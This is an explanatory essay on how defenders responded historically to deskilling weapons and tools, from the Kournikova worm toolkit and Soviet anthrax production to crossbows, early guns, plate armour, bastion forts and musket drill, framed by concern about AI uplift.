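# How defenders adapted when deskilling weapons and tools spread

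## What does it mean for a weapon or tool to be deskilled?

A weapon or tool is deskilled when it is changed so that its user needs less training or knowledge to get a given result. Most deskilling is harmless, as with cameras that focus automatically. It becomes a security problem when the result is injury, theft or destruction. The usual historical examples are the crossbow, the early handgun and dynamite, and a more recent one is ready-made programs for attacking computers. Armies, cities, lawmakers, software makers and police responded in different ways and at different speeds. AI has renewed interest in this history. In June 2026, the security agencies of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, warned that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors", according to Dawn's *Five Eyes spy alliance warns AI can outpace cybersecurity norms*.

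Deskilling separates the person who builds a tool from the person who runs it, as happened with a computer worm in February 2001. An 18-year-old near Buenos Aires, who called himself Kalamar, offered a program on his website that generated worms, programs that copy themselves between machines. Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old in the Dutch town of Sneek, used it to make a worm that posed as a photograph of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. Opening the attachment sent copies to everyone in the victim's address book. The worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers, as Lambers (2001) recounts in *Prosecution of Author of "Kournikova" Virus*. De Wit said he had no programming skills, according to a paper from GIAC, a body that certifies security professionals. Kalamar took his program down after a television station mentioned his alias, Lemos and Alijo (2001) reported in *"Anna" virus toolkit pulled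 from Net*, but by then the worm had spread worldwide.

Uplift is how much more people succeed with access to a tool than they could without it. De Wit's uplift is the difference between what he did with the generator and what he could have done without it. Because some people succeed without the tool, measuring uplift requires comparing results with and without it.

A novice is a person with little or no training in a particular task, even if they know a lot about related ones. The Dutch court found that de Wit "was not a layman in the field of computer viruses", as Blincoe (2001) reported in *Kournikova virus kiddie gets 150 hours community service*. He worked in a computer shop and had collected, by his own count, about 7,200 viruses. He was a novice at writing worms but a keen amateur in related areas, so his case is weak evidence about what a complete beginner could do.

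In *Tracking and Tracing Cyber Attacks* (2002), Howard Lipson wrote that attacks had grown more sophisticated over two decades while the average attacker knew less. He attributed this to experts, who routinely built toolkits that a novice could run with the click of a mouse. Lipson worked at the CERT Coordination Center, a US team that coordinates responses to internet attacks. The centre handled 6 incidents in 1988 and 52,658 in 2001. The internet also grew enormously in those years, so we can't tell from these counts how much of the rise came from toolkits.

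### Know-how that does not fit in a manual

Kalamar could put everything his users needed into a program, but many other skills are hard to package this way. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to pass on in writing and learn instead by practice, by watching others, or by trial and error. Tucker (2008), writing about biological weapons, distinguished personal tacit knowledge, such as a feel for laboratory equipment, from communal tacit knowledge, which grows out of close work among specialists.

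In the Soviet era, a Russian institute sent its anthrax weapon to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan for production. The plant's staff were professionals with state backing, and they received samples and extensive written protocols, but they still took five years to make the weapon, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. The gaps in their knowledge closed only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the protocol to local equipment and conditions took three more years of testing.

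For this reason some writers define deskilling by its effect on tacit knowledge. Tucker (2011), in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, described it as a gradual decline in the tacit knowledge that a technology requires, and reported a dispute over whether building whole genomes was being deskilled. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, wrote that standardisation or machinery usually reduces the need for craft skill in some parts of the work, while other parts still require specialists, equipment and troubleshooting. They warned against taking the word to mean, as people often do, that any layperson can now do the whole job.

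An example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, and a novice who reaches any step has a 50% chance of completing it. The chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. A tool that guarantees success at one step doubles that chance to about 6%, which is real uplift, but the novice will still usually fail. One tool can cover all the steps of a computer attack more easily than those of a laboratory project, because most of the steps in a computer attack are software and can be combined in one package.

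### Skill, ability and professional norms

In a July 2026 essay, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that computers have separated skill from ability, two words that used to mean much the same thing. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks this was partly bravado, but whatever they could do came from understanding the systems. He contrasted them with "script kiddies", slang for people who attack computers with tools that others wrote and with little idea of how the tools work. Script kiddies have ability without skill, and Schneier expects AI to widen the gap between the two quickly.

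Schneier also argues that people learn a moral code during the long training a profession requires. He thinks this explains why murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare, even though any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows where to place explosives. People who get the ability from a tool skip that training, and often belong to no profession whose rules might restrain them.

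Schneier offers no figures for this, and a reader commenting under his essay gave a rival explanation, that years of study demand self-control and teachers tend to fail students they consider dangerous. On that view, training filters people more than it improves them. Both explanations have the same implication for deskilling, because someone with a ready-made tool skips both the lessons and the filter.

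The Kournikova pair only partly supports Schneier's argument. De Wit said of his victims in an online statement that "it's their own fault they got infected", which is roughly the attitude Schneier has in mind. But Kalamar had the skill and still published a worm generator for anyone to use. If norms do restrain skilled people, it is probably because they belong to a profession that polices its members, and a self-taught teenager doesn't belong to one.

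### How many people want to do harm?

An obvious objection to worrying about easy tools is that few people want to do serious harm, so making harm easier changes little. Schneier himself made this case years earlier. After a failed car bombing in New York, he noted in *Where Are All the Terrorist Attacks?* (2010) that guns, bombs and crowded targets are easy to come by, and asked why attacks were so rare. Part of his answer, in the post *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?*, was that it is hard to bring together the people, the plot and the materials, but the more important part was that there are few terrorists. He made the same point about cyberterrorism in *What Happened to Cyber 9/11?* (2018).

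That post also quotes a different explanation from Rob Graham, who thought that violent people and technical people have different motives, so those who want to commit cyberterrorism seldom can. This is reassuring only while attacks require skill, because a deskilled tool could give violent people the ability they lack. In *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, Klempner (2026) similarly judges that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has.

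How many new users a deskilled tool brings in very likely differs from one harm to another. Few people would commit mass murder, whatever the tools. Far more will try fraud, vandalism or a prank, and for those harms a tool can bring in people who aren't motivated enough to get through any training. De Wit, who said he only wanted to demonstrate how naive computer users were, probably would not have studied for a year to do it.

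### What a tool can make cheaper

A would-be attacker faces at least four costs, and a new tool may lower some of them and leave others alone.

- **Training time** is the practice a person needs before the tool works in their hands.
- **Knowledge** is what the person has to understand. It can arrive without practice, as it did at Stepnogorsk, where the staff had the written protocols and still could not produce the weapon.
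- **Money** covers equipment, materials and labour. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, noted that a commercial language model could then produce 750 words for $0.002. That took most of the expense out of writing scam emails tailored to a single recipient.
- **Helpers** are the other people an attack requires. Conspiracies are hard to hold together, and a tool that lets one person do the work of five removes four people who might talk, blunder or back out.

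A weapon or tool is deskilled, in the sense used here, only when using it comes to require less training time or knowledge. Price is not part of the definition, so a cheap weapon that takes years to master has not been deskilled. Price and required skill often fall together, though, so it is easy to mistake an effect of lower prices for an effect of deskilling.

### Counting the harm

A simple formula helps to keep these effects apart:

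*expected harm = attackers × attempts each × chance of success × damage per success*

If 100 skilled attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 20% of the time and do $1,000 of damage with each success, the expected harm is $200,000 a year. If a tool then raises the pool to 10,000 people, most of them novices, and the average success rate falls to 5%, expected harm rises to $5 million, assuming attempts per person and damage per success stay the same. Harm is 25 times larger because the pool grew a hundredfold while the success rate fell only by a factor of four. To bring harm back to $200,000 by lowering the success rate alone, defenders would have to cut it to 0.2%.

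Even that understates the task, because the original 100 attackers are still active. If they keep succeeding 20% of the time, they alone account for $200,000, so the total would return to its old level only if every attempt by the other 9,900 failed.

The tool adds less damage if few people want to attack. If at most 300 people do, it can add only 200 newcomers. At a 5% success rate they would do $100,000 of damage, which raises the total by half instead of multiplying it by 25. Novices with the same tool also tend to succeed or fail together. Another commenter on Schneier's essay noted that a defence that stops one script kiddie stops all of them, though a hole that lets one in can let them all in. A single fix may therefore defeat thousands of novices at once, which it could never do against thousands of independent experts.

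*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack using the same four factors and estimates how AI would change each one. Most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and the rest came from human experts. No single factor drove the increase in risk across all nine, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The researchers ask readers to treat the numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Even so, the results are a reason not to think of deskilling only as growth in the number of attackers.

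An expected value also hides rare, very large losses. The 5,000 successes in the example average $1,000 each, but the average would be the same if 4,999 of them cost $100 and one cost about $4.5 million. Defenders preparing for the first case need better locks, while those facing the second also need a plan for when the locks fail. Murray and colleagues found this skew when nine human experts assessed ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. A minority of very high values pulled the mean above the middle half of the results.

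The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given amount of effort on each side. Theorists disagree about what changes it. It differs from total harm, which can rise because more people attack, even if each attack is no more likely to succeed.

### Five kinds of response

Defenders can act on any term in the formula. Anderljung and Hazell sort defenders' options into three groups by when they interrupt a misuse. Some limit what people are able to do beforehand, some apply while the misuse is causing harm, and some apply afterwards. Five groups fit the historical cases better.

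| Response | What defenders do | What it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Change the target so that attacks on it fail more often or do less damage | Chance of success, damage |
| Access restriction | Limit who may make, sell, own or use a tool, by ban, licence or controlled release | Number of attackers |
| Detection | Spot an attack, or preparations for one, in time to act | Chance of success |
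| Punishment | Impose penalties on attackers and so discourage others | Number of attackers, attempts |
| Recovery | Repair the damage and compensate the victims | Damage per success |

In practice, these responses depend on one another. Punishment requires finding the culprit, and Lipson observed that many toolkits already hid their users' tracks, so they gave novices the anonymity of an expert as well as the means to attack. De Wit turned himself in and received 150 hours of community service for an offence with a maximum sentence of four years in prison. Lambers describes the case as the first Dutch prosecution for spreading a computer virus. Recovery can lead to hardening when the cost falls on someone able to prevent the loss. US law limits cardholders' liability for credit card fraud, which gives financial institutions a reason to invest in security.

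Restricting access has a drawback that the formula leaves out: it can also stop people who mean no harm. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and consider limits on capability imprecise, best kept for cases where the potential damage is high and later measures are not enough. Restrictions can also target materials instead of knowledge. Much of the export control connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, covers the chemicals and their ingredients rather than information about how toxic they are or how to produce them.

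## How much training did crossbows and early guns really save?

Crossbows and early guns broadly did take less strength and less skill at aiming than longbows, but a soldier still had a good deal else to learn. The familiar claim that a peasant could learn either weapon in a few days, while a longbowman needed years of practice, would make them the clearest early case of deskilling. That claim leaves out the other things a soldier had to learn, and it doesn't separate how long a man trained from how much money his ruler spent on training him.

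### Where the force of a shot comes from

An archer bends a bow by muscle and holds it bent while aiming. The bow's draw weight is the force needed to pull the string fully back. Bows from the *Mary Rose*, a warship of Henry VIII that sank in 1545, have draw weights of 100 to 180 pounds, and the heaviest are around three times what archers might use today, according to World Archery's *The history of the English longbow*. Archaeologists have tentatively identified some of the ship's archers by their malformed shoulder blades, which they think came from pulling heavy bows since childhood.

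A crossbow is a short, stiff bow fixed across a stock, with a catch that holds the string back so the user can aim without straining. The user can draw the string with a lever or a winch. The energy stored is roughly half the draw weight multiplied by the distance the string travels. A crossbow's string travels much less far than a longbow's, so the bow must be much stiffer to store the same energy. A 150-pound longbow drawn through 24 inches stores about as much as a 600-pound crossbow drawn through 6 inches. An ordinary man can draw 600 pounds with a winch, but only slowly. A skilled user of the heavy steel crossbow could shoot about two bolts a minute, whereas the Musée de l'Armée's *Birth of the modern state and development of artillery* gives a rate of up to about ten arrows a minute for the English archers at Agincourt in 1415.

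A gun's energy comes from the powder, so the shooter's strength hardly matters, and the hard part is handling the powder. Most early guns were matchlocks, which fired when a smouldering cord touched a small pan of powder. To reload, the soldier had to measure out powder, ram down a ball and fill the pan while keeping a cord that burned at both ends away from the powder he carried.

### Days, months or years?

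There is little evidence on how long it took to learn the crossbow. History Hit's *What Was the Difference Between the Crossbow and Longbow in Medieval Warfare?* repeats the claim that peasants could be taught to use it quickly, but adds that the weapon was expensive and that its main users were well-trained mercenaries. The historian Laura Crombie describes shooting guilds in towns in northern France and the Low Countries that staged elaborate crossbow contests, including one at Oudenaarde in 1328. Guild members evidently thought practice improved their shooting, but the contests don't show how well a beginner would have done. The argument that the crossbow was quick to learn is based mostly on how the weapon works.

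More evidence survives about guns. *Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers* (2017), an essay on the blog Bow vs. Musket by a hobby historian who shoots both bows and muskets, collects what English soldiers wrote at the time. Robert Barret warned in 1598 that unskilled men with firearms might hurt themselves more than they helped. In a skirmish at the siege of Leith, in Scotland, a poorly trained man scooped up powder while still holding his lit match, and the explosion killed and injured more men than the fighting did.

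Two remarks by Humfrey Barwick, a veteran of the wars in France and the Low Countries, come closest to giving a figure. He thought that six days would train a pikeman better than sixty would train a musketeer. According to a reader of the blog, he also claimed that after a few months with his gun he could shoot at least as well as England's best archers. Barwick was not neutral. He wrote the pamphlet, which the blog reprints as *A Brief Discourse by Humfrey Barwick*, to refute Sir John Smythe, the longbow's chief defender. Still, his remarks suggest that training took months, rather than a few days or a whole childhood.

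A useful archer may not have needed a childhood of practice. Bow vs. Musket argues that only the best English archers did, and a reader suggested that the two weapons have different learning curves. On this view, a new musketeer might take as long as a new archer to become more dangerous to the enemy than to his own side, but he would soon stop improving after that, while the archer would gain strength and accuracy for years. This is a guess, but it is plausible and fits the author's experience that a musket is far easier to aim.

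From 1573, Elizabethan officials gave formal training with guns and pikes to selected companies, called trained bands, and left the rest of the militia largely with bows and no formal training. This runs against the familiar claim that guns took less training than bows. Barret approved of leaving bows to untrained men, since most men could handle them. But nearly every Englishman already had some experience of archery, because the law required it.

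That law also kept the Crown's costs down, because men practised archery in their own time and paid fines if they neglected it. Gunners had to be paid for training days, and they used up powder. A 1567 plan to train 4,000 men with the harquebus, a lighter gun than the musket, would have cost £16,656 a year. That is a little over £4 a man, or about 125 days' pay at the ordinary wage of eight pence a day, and the government dropped the plan. The gun was deskilled in that it took up less of a man's time than the longbow, but it cost the Crown more. The blogger later conceded in a comment under the essay that "not cheaper to train" would have made a better title.

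### The longbow puzzle

Economists have used a similar contrast to explain why so few rulers adopted the longbow. Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, open with Halidon Hill in 1333, where by their account an English army of 8,000 with longbows destroyed a Scottish force of some 15,000 and lost 14 men. They consider the longbow the best missile weapon in Europe for over a century, and yet only England made it a mainstay. France and Scotland kept the crossbow and kept losing. Their explanation runs as follows:

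1. A ruler has to fear foreign armies and also nobles at home who might seize the throne.
2. The longbow is the better weapon against foreign armies, but only if the ruler trains large numbers of subjects to use it.
3. Those subjects keep their skill, and longbows are cheap and easy to make, so a rebellious noble could raise an army of archers. The crossbow is harder to make and does not require a trained populace.
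4. A ruler who is secure at home therefore chooses the longbow, and an insecure one settles for the crossbow.

In a simplified model, a ruler should adopt the longbow when *F > r × T*, where *F* is the gain against foreign enemies, *r* is the added chance of being overthrown and *T* is the loss he would suffer if overthrown. Suppose *T* is 100 and *F* is 5. If trained archers add 2 percentage points to the chance of being overthrown, the expected loss is 2 and the ruler should adopt the longbow. If they add 10 points, the expected loss is 10, and he does better with the crossbow even though he will lose battles abroad.

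The theory reverses the usual worry about deskilled weapons. In it, the weapon that needed less training was safer for a government because it was costly and hard to make. A weapon that took years to learn became dangerous once the whole population had trained with it.

England may not have been so stable. When Schneier (2016) posted the paper's abstract in *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision*, a reader replied with a list of English upheavals that included the overthrow of Edward II, the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, Henry IV's coup and the Wars of the Roses. Another reader quoted the paper's argument that France was worse off, with borders that advanced and retreated between 1100 and 1450. The theory requires only that England was more stable than France. But English kings had also armed their subjects long before Halidon Hill. Spencer (2025) notes in *Change and Continuity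 in English Armies, 1453–1513* that a law of 1181 obliged all freeborn men to serve with arms suited to their income. The longbow may have spread in England partly because this duty already existed.

France is also an awkward case, because its king was willing to arm commoners with bows. In 1448 Charles VII ordered his parishes to supply bowmen, and his officials looked for men skilled with either the bow or the crossbow, according to TIFAM's *One Bowman from Every Parish*. But he took only selected men and had royal officers supervise them, which is roughly what a ruler worried about revolt would do.

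The larger problem is the assumption that the crossbow was inferior. In *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs*, DeVries (1997) questioned the old belief that longbow arrows decided England's famous victories. At Patay in 1429, French cavalry routed English archers before they had finished preparing their position. Sieges also favoured the crossbow, as some of Schneier's readers pointed out. Slow loading matters less behind a wall, and a crossbowman can wait with his weapon drawn, which an archer can't do for long. The military writer William E. Welsh observes that England and France each used both weapons. In the thesis *The Technological Development of the Bow and the Crossbow in the Later Middle Ages*, Gorman compared more than two hundred surviving weapons, found no single line of development for the crossbow, and blamed oversimplification for much of the confusion about how both weapons performed.

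Even the costs of the two weapons are in dispute. The Fitzwilliam Museum's *The Crossbow in Battle* credits the crossbow with "relative cheapness". A book review in De Re Militari points out that the longbow depended on separate guilds of bow makers, arrow makers and string makers, and almost all the yew in the *Mary Rose* bows came from the Continent. A villager could make some kind of bow, but probably not one like those. Allen and Leeson give a good reason why an insecure king might fear a nation of archers, but they are less convincing when they argue that this fear kept the crossbow in use, since the crossbow had military merits of its own.

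### Why the English gave up the longbow

When Edward IV invaded France in 1475, nearly nine in ten of his 11,451 men were archers, according to Spencer's figures. By the 1590s, most English military writers thought the bow was obsolete.

The best-known explanation for the English army's switch from longbows to firearms is a shortage of good archers. Esper (1965), in *The Replacement of the Longbow by Firearms in the English Army*, argued that the longbow was still the better weapon when the army dropped it, but that archers' skill had declined. *The Medieval English Longbow*, a university thesis, makes the same argument and stresses the constant practice the weapon demanded. Some contemporaries complained of this decline. In a passage quoted by The Bowyers' Company, the London chronicler John Stow wrote in 1598 that enclosure of the commons had left archers without room to shoot, so they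 went to bowling alleys and dicing houses. The bow and arrow makers petitioned against the bowling alleys in 1604, though their own trade depended on archery.

Bow vs. Musket claims to have listed every published English commentary of the century on bows and guns, and reports that none names quick or cheap training as an advantage of firearms. If a shortage of archers had driven the change to guns, supporters of the gun should have stressed how fast they could train a gunner. Smythe, who wanted to keep the bow, also denied that Englishmen had grown too weak to draw it. The lack of any mention of training is weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers were advising a country that already had archers and had little reason to ask how long a complete beginner would take to train.

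Sir Roger Williams and Smythe argued about the weapons' performance. Williams, a veteran of the Low Countries, wrote in 1590 that he would rather have 500 musketeers than 1,500 archers, according to Bow vs. Musket's *Sir Roger William's Briefe Discourse of VVarre* (2015). One of his reasons was that archers lost the strength to draw their bows after a few months in the field. A gun's force doesn't depend on the shooter's strength, so guns reduced the need for fitness as well as practice. Smythe replied that at 180 to 240 yards harquebusiers would not hit ten archers with 10,000 shots. Both men were partisans, and neither figure came from a trial.

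Bows were cheaper than guns, so cost can't explain why the English switched. *King Henry VIII's Army, Part II*, by Cruickshank, describes how guns needed paid training and powder, and how their mechanisms suffered from damp and rough handling. Expense more likely explains why the change took so long. Spencer cites several historians who think the English kept the bow because they kept winning with it, as at Flodden in 1513. Fashion may have played some part in the eventual change. William Garrard's *The Arte of VVarre* (1591) observed that foreign armies never used archers, though the English could also have had good reason to copy what had worked for those armies.

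The performance of guns probably best explains why commanders wanted them. Esper's point about practice is more useful for explaining why archery was hard to revive, since a generation that had not grown up with heavy bows could not learn to use them in a season.

### Guns in the coroners' records

Military writers tell us little about how civilians coped with guns. For *Firearms accidents in sixteenth-century England*, Gunn and Gromelski (2023) studied coroners' inquests, the official inquiries into sudden deaths. In about 9,000 reports of accidental deaths, from almost every county, they found 96 that involved guns or gunpowder, the first from 1519. Gun deaths stayed well below 1% of the total until around 1580, then rose to around 2% in the last two decades of the century.

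Before 1560, artisans made up 40% of the gun users in these reports. Some were smiths who repaired guns, and others worked in crafts that required skilled hands, such as bookbinding. Later the typical user was a yeoman, a prosperous farmer. Yeomen made up 40% of users of known status over the whole century and were the most frequent owners by its end.

This looks like guns spreading from people who understood mechanisms to people who only wanted to use them. It could equally reflect wealth, because yeomen were growing richer, and Gunn and Gromelski suggest that some bought guns to show it. Artisans also lived in towns, where guns arrived first. With only 96 deaths, the early percentages are based on few people, and accident records may well over-represent the careless.

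The reports are better evidence of what users found difficult. More than half of the accidents happened when a gun went off unexpectedly, and in nearly one in ten the person handling the gun did not know it was loaded. In 1597 a labourer in Westmorland could not get his gun to fire, and a yeoman came to help. They gave up and carried it home, where it went off in the yeoman's hands and hit the labourer in the stomach. But accidents do not measure how hard a weapon is to learn. Archery was the most dangerous pastime in the same inquests, according to *Everyday life and accidental death in sixteenth-century England*, a case study from the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, though far more people practised archery.

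### Where the skill went

Crossbows and guns saved their users strength and years of practice, but the deskilling was partial because much of the skill moved to other people. Craftsmen had to make reliable catches, steel bows and gun locks. Officers had to drill men to load in a fixed order and stay apart, since a stray spark could set off a neighbour's powder. Armies had to keep powder dry and deliver it to the men using it.

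A person shooting alone could do without most of the drill. Hunters in the inquests often loaded many small pellets, which made a hit more likely even with poor aim. People also kept guns loaded at home, sometimes for a month or more, so they could finish the slow loading long before the shot. The new weapons therefore probably saved a lone shooter more training than they saved a soldier in the ranks.

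## How did armies and cities protect themselves against crossbows and guns?

To a soldier facing a crossbow or gun, the force of the shot mattered more than the shooter's training. Soldiers wore stronger armour, cities rebuilt their walls, and commanders rearranged their troops to protect slow-loading shooters and use them more effectively. Each change took generations. Armour eventually failed to keep up with guns, but the new walls and drill stayed in use for centuries.

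### From mail to plate

Until the thirteenth century, a well-equipped European fighter wore mail, a shirt of tens of thousands of linked iron rings, over a quilted jacket. Much of what we know about how well armour worked comes from Alan Williams, who spent some thirty years examining armour with a microscope in museums around the world, according to De Re Militari's review of his book *The Knight and the Blast Furnace*. In *The manufacture of armour in Medieval Europe*, Williams compares the energy a weapon delivered with the energy needed to pierce the armour. He measures both in joules (J), and one joule can lift a kilogram about ten centimetres.

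In one researcher's tests, an arrowhead needed 120 joules (J) to pierce mail and the jacket behind it. A longbow arrow left the string with 80 to 100 J and a crossbow bolt with 100 to 200 J, and either might lose half its energy in flight. Mail would therefore stop most arrows, but not a bolt from a strong crossbow at close range.

The top crossbow figure is doubtful. Williams took the speed of a modern target bolt from a 90-pound crossbow and applied it to a 100-gram bolt. A 90-pound bow could store that much energy only if its string travelled nearly a metre. The 600-pound crossbow described earlier stores about 200 J, but some of that never reaches the bolt, so 200 J is best treated as an upper limit.

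Powerful crossbows were in use by the twelfth century, but armor took more than 250 years to adapt fully. From the middle of the thirteenth century, horsemen added plates at the knees and shins, and many wore a "coat of plates" over their mail. The plates grew larger and fewer during the fourteenth century, and by the early fifteenth a rich man could cover almost his whole body in them.

Metallurgy explains much of the delay. Early furnaces never melted the iron, so it came out as a lump full of slag, the waste from the ore. Slag made a plate brittle in the direction of a blow. Cracks did less damage to mail and small riveted plates because they stopped at the next gap. A one-piece breastplate weighed 2.5 to 4.5 kg and needed a lump of at least 10 kg, more than small furnaces could easily produce. In the fourteenth century, ironmasters in Lombardy built bigger furnaces and ran them so that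 the iron absorbed more carbon. The carbon removed some of the slag and turned the iron into steel, which an armourer could harden further by heating and quenching. Buyers who paid for a maker's mark usually got better protection. Among the north Italian pieces that Williams examined, 45 of the 72 with a mark had been hardened, compared with 12 of the 44 without one.

Plate also became cheaper. A mail shirt could take a craftsman 100 days to make, and wages rose after the Black Death. In the fifteenth century, a mail shirt from the German town of Iserlohn cost 4.59 gulden and plate armour 4.33. Armourers might have moved to plate for that reason alone, so we can't credit the whole change to the crossbow.

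### Why weight ended the contest

Good plate armour stopped arrows. Williams (2025) reports in *What can scientific analysis tell us about the effectiveness of medieval arms and armour?* that an arrow needed 55 J to pierce 1 mm of mild steel, 110 J for 1.5 mm and 175 J for 2 mm. Mild steel roughly matches the cheap armour issued to common soldiers. Against the harder steel that most Italian armourers used, an arrowhead with 100 J of energy penetrated only 9 mm, and the padding underneath would have absorbed that.

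Guns delivered far more energy, as the figures that Williams collected show.

| Weapon | Energy on leaving the weapon |
|---|---|
| Longbow arrow | 80–100 J |
| Crossbow bolt | 100–200 J |
| Handgun, 1300s | about 250 J |
| Handgun, early 1400s | 500–1,000 J |
| Wheellock pistol | 917 J |
| Arquebus, 1500s | 1,752 J |
| Musket, 1500s | 3,125 J |

The last three come from firing trials of old guns in the arsenal at Graz, Austria. The testers used modern gunpowder, so shots fired with the original powder may have been weaker.

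A round lead ball is worse at piercing metal than a pointed arrow, and needed about 900 J to get through 1.9 mm of wrought iron. The energy required rises with thickness according to a simple rule:

*energy needed ∝ thickness^1.6*

Doubling the thickness therefore triples the energy needed. Scaling up from the 900 J result suggests that a plate about 3 mm thick would stop an arquebus ball at the muzzle, and one just over 4 mm thick a musket ball. These are rough estimates based on flat, poor-quality iron struck square on. Historical metal also varied a good deal, and according to Book and Sword's *How Much Does the Protection of Low-Tech Armour Vary?*, there are no known tests on plate that matches its different grades.

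Armourers made breastplates thick enough to stop a musket ball. The thickest went from around 2 mm in the fifteenth century to around 6 mm by the late sixteenth, some 150 years after handguns first came into wide use. But a man could not wear metal that thick all over, because tripling the thickness of a whole 15 kg suit would bring it to 45 kg. Suits instead rose to about 25 kg, with the extra metal mostly where a wound was most likely to kill. During the seventeenth century, horsemen gave up their leg armour and then their arm pieces to keep a thick breastplate, and most foot soldiers gave up armour altogether.

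The wearer or his employer paid for armour, so people with more money were better protected. Many buyers kept to armour of the old, comfortable weight, which left them exposed to guns. Common soldiers wore armour made of the softest metal, or none at all.

### Walls against cannon

Cannon are only partly a case of deskilling, because they gave skilled attackers a new power rather than letting novices do what experts already could. They were heavy and expensive, and specialists ran them. Pepper (2000), in *Sword and Spade*, recounts that in 1488 Florence hired two architects at seven florins a month to take charge of its artillery, siege machines and fortresses.

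Medieval builders made walls high to keep out men with ladders. Siena's walls ran for seven kilometres and stood 6 to 10 metres high but were only 1 to 1.5 metres thick, according to *L'organizzazione militare della repubblica di Siena, 1524-1555* (Pessina, 2022), a study based on the city's archives. Cannon could break a wall like that near its foot and bring down everything above. The towers could not carry heavy guns, so defenders had trouble shooting back. In 1526 Florentine and papal gunners set up in a meadow outside the north gate and bombarded Siena for several days without return fire.

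The solution was the bastion fort. Builders made the walls low, thick and sloping, and backed them with earth that absorbed cannonballs. Internal buttresses could hold up the earth even after guns had shot away the front. Arrowhead-shaped platforms called bastions stuck out from the wall at intervals. Guns in their sides fired along the wall and across the front of the next bastion, so attackers had no blind spot to shelter in. A wide ditch kept attackers further away. The new fortifications also gave men with light guns a safe place to shoot from. One of Siena's bastions had about thirty loopholes for them.

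Parker (2022), in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, dates the first guns that could smash down walls to the 1430s and the first fortresses that could withstand them to the 1520s. Italians felt the danger most sharply in 1494, when a French army invaded with mobile artillery (*Scholarly study of war in 16th century*, The Christian Science Monitor). By these dates, the new fortresses appeared about 90 years after the guns and about 30 years after the invasion. Many books call the fortress design the *trace italienne*, a name Parker has withdrawn because he could find no use of it before his own 1972 book.

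Most cities took far longer to build the forts than engineers had taken to design them. Lucca started modernising its walls in 1513 and finished in 1650. The first of Rome's 18 planned bastions cost 40,000 scudi, and all 18 would have cost 450,000. Rome gave up the plan after modernising less than a fifth of its old perimeter, mostly around the papal quarter, leaving the rest of the city behind ancient walls.

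Ramparts of rammed earth were cheaper to build than those with a brick skin. When Lucca asked the Spanish commander Alessandro Farnese to judge its fortification plans, he replied that any of them would leave the city liable to fall within four days, and he recommended earth ramparts without the brick. Pepper describes how builders packed earth and brushwood round a timber frame and covered it with turf. Such a rampart could carry heavy guns, but it needed constant upkeep because rain washed out the soil and rotted the timber.

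### Did its walls ruin Siena?

Pessina uses the accounts to dispute the claim that Siena ruined itself by spending on fortifications. The city's largest new bastion cost 2,000 scudi, and a small earth one on the coast cost 50. The treasury's highest known spending in a year was 70,000 scudi, in 1529. Siena is the standard example of a small state ruined in this way. The historian Judith Hook made the case in 1977, and Parker took it up in his book on the period.

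But the walls were a heavier burden than those prices suggest. In 1528 the official in charge of them had a budget of about 15,000 scudi, about a fifth of that peak year's spending, and the state was close to bankruptcy. To pay for the bastions it minted copper coins, which a chronicler blamed for much trouble. When a stretch of wall collapsed in 1532, the government sold pardons to killers to help pay for the repairs, and later taxed its subject towns for the rest. Some residents bought the lime for their own section, and people who had cut illegal windows in the wall often had to repair it. In January 1553 the city called out its entire able-bodied population for a day of unpaid work on the defences.

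Siena's walls kept attackers out, as their builders intended, but they protected the garrison much better than the poor and the weak. After Siena's army and its French allies lost the battle of Marciano in August 1554, the city held out for almost nine months against a much larger force, and every assault failed. In February 1555 the French commander expelled 4,400 "useless mouths", people who ate but could not fight. After eight days trapped outside the walls, half of them were dead, according to History of War's *Siege of Siena, January 1553- April 1555*. Hunger ended the siege in April.

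Historians disagree about whether forts helped small states. Thomas Arnold argued that forts let them resist great powers with few soldiers and little money. David Parrott replied that forts are useless without a field army to relieve them, and use up the money that would pay for one. Siena fits parts of both arguments. Its walls held, but once its field army was gone they could only delay defeat. Pessina blames the defeat on Siena's quarrelling politicians and bad diplomacy, and he is probably right that cheaper walls would not have saved it.

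### Pikes, volleys and drill

In the open, cavalry could ride down a man while he reloaded a crossbow or a gun. Pikemen, who stood in dense blocks with spears about five metres long, could keep horsemen away, but their formation made them an easy target. In 1522, at Bicocca, near Milan, Swiss pikemen charged a fortified line of gunners and lost heavily. Armies therefore combined pikemen and gunners. The pikemen protected the gunners while they reloaded, and the gunners shot at whatever threatened the pikemen. This was normal in western Europe by the middle of the sixteenth century, a little over a hundred years after handguns had come into wide use.

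Slow loading was still a problem. In December 1594 Count Willem Lodewijk of Nassau, a commander in the Dutch revolt against Spain, wrote to his cousin Maurice with a solution he had worked out from a Roman-era book on Greek drill. Each rank would fire together, then march to the back to reload while the next rank fired. If marching back and reloading took 60 seconds and a new rank fired every 10 seconds, six ranks could keep firing in turn, and the enemy would never have a full minute between volleys in which to charge.

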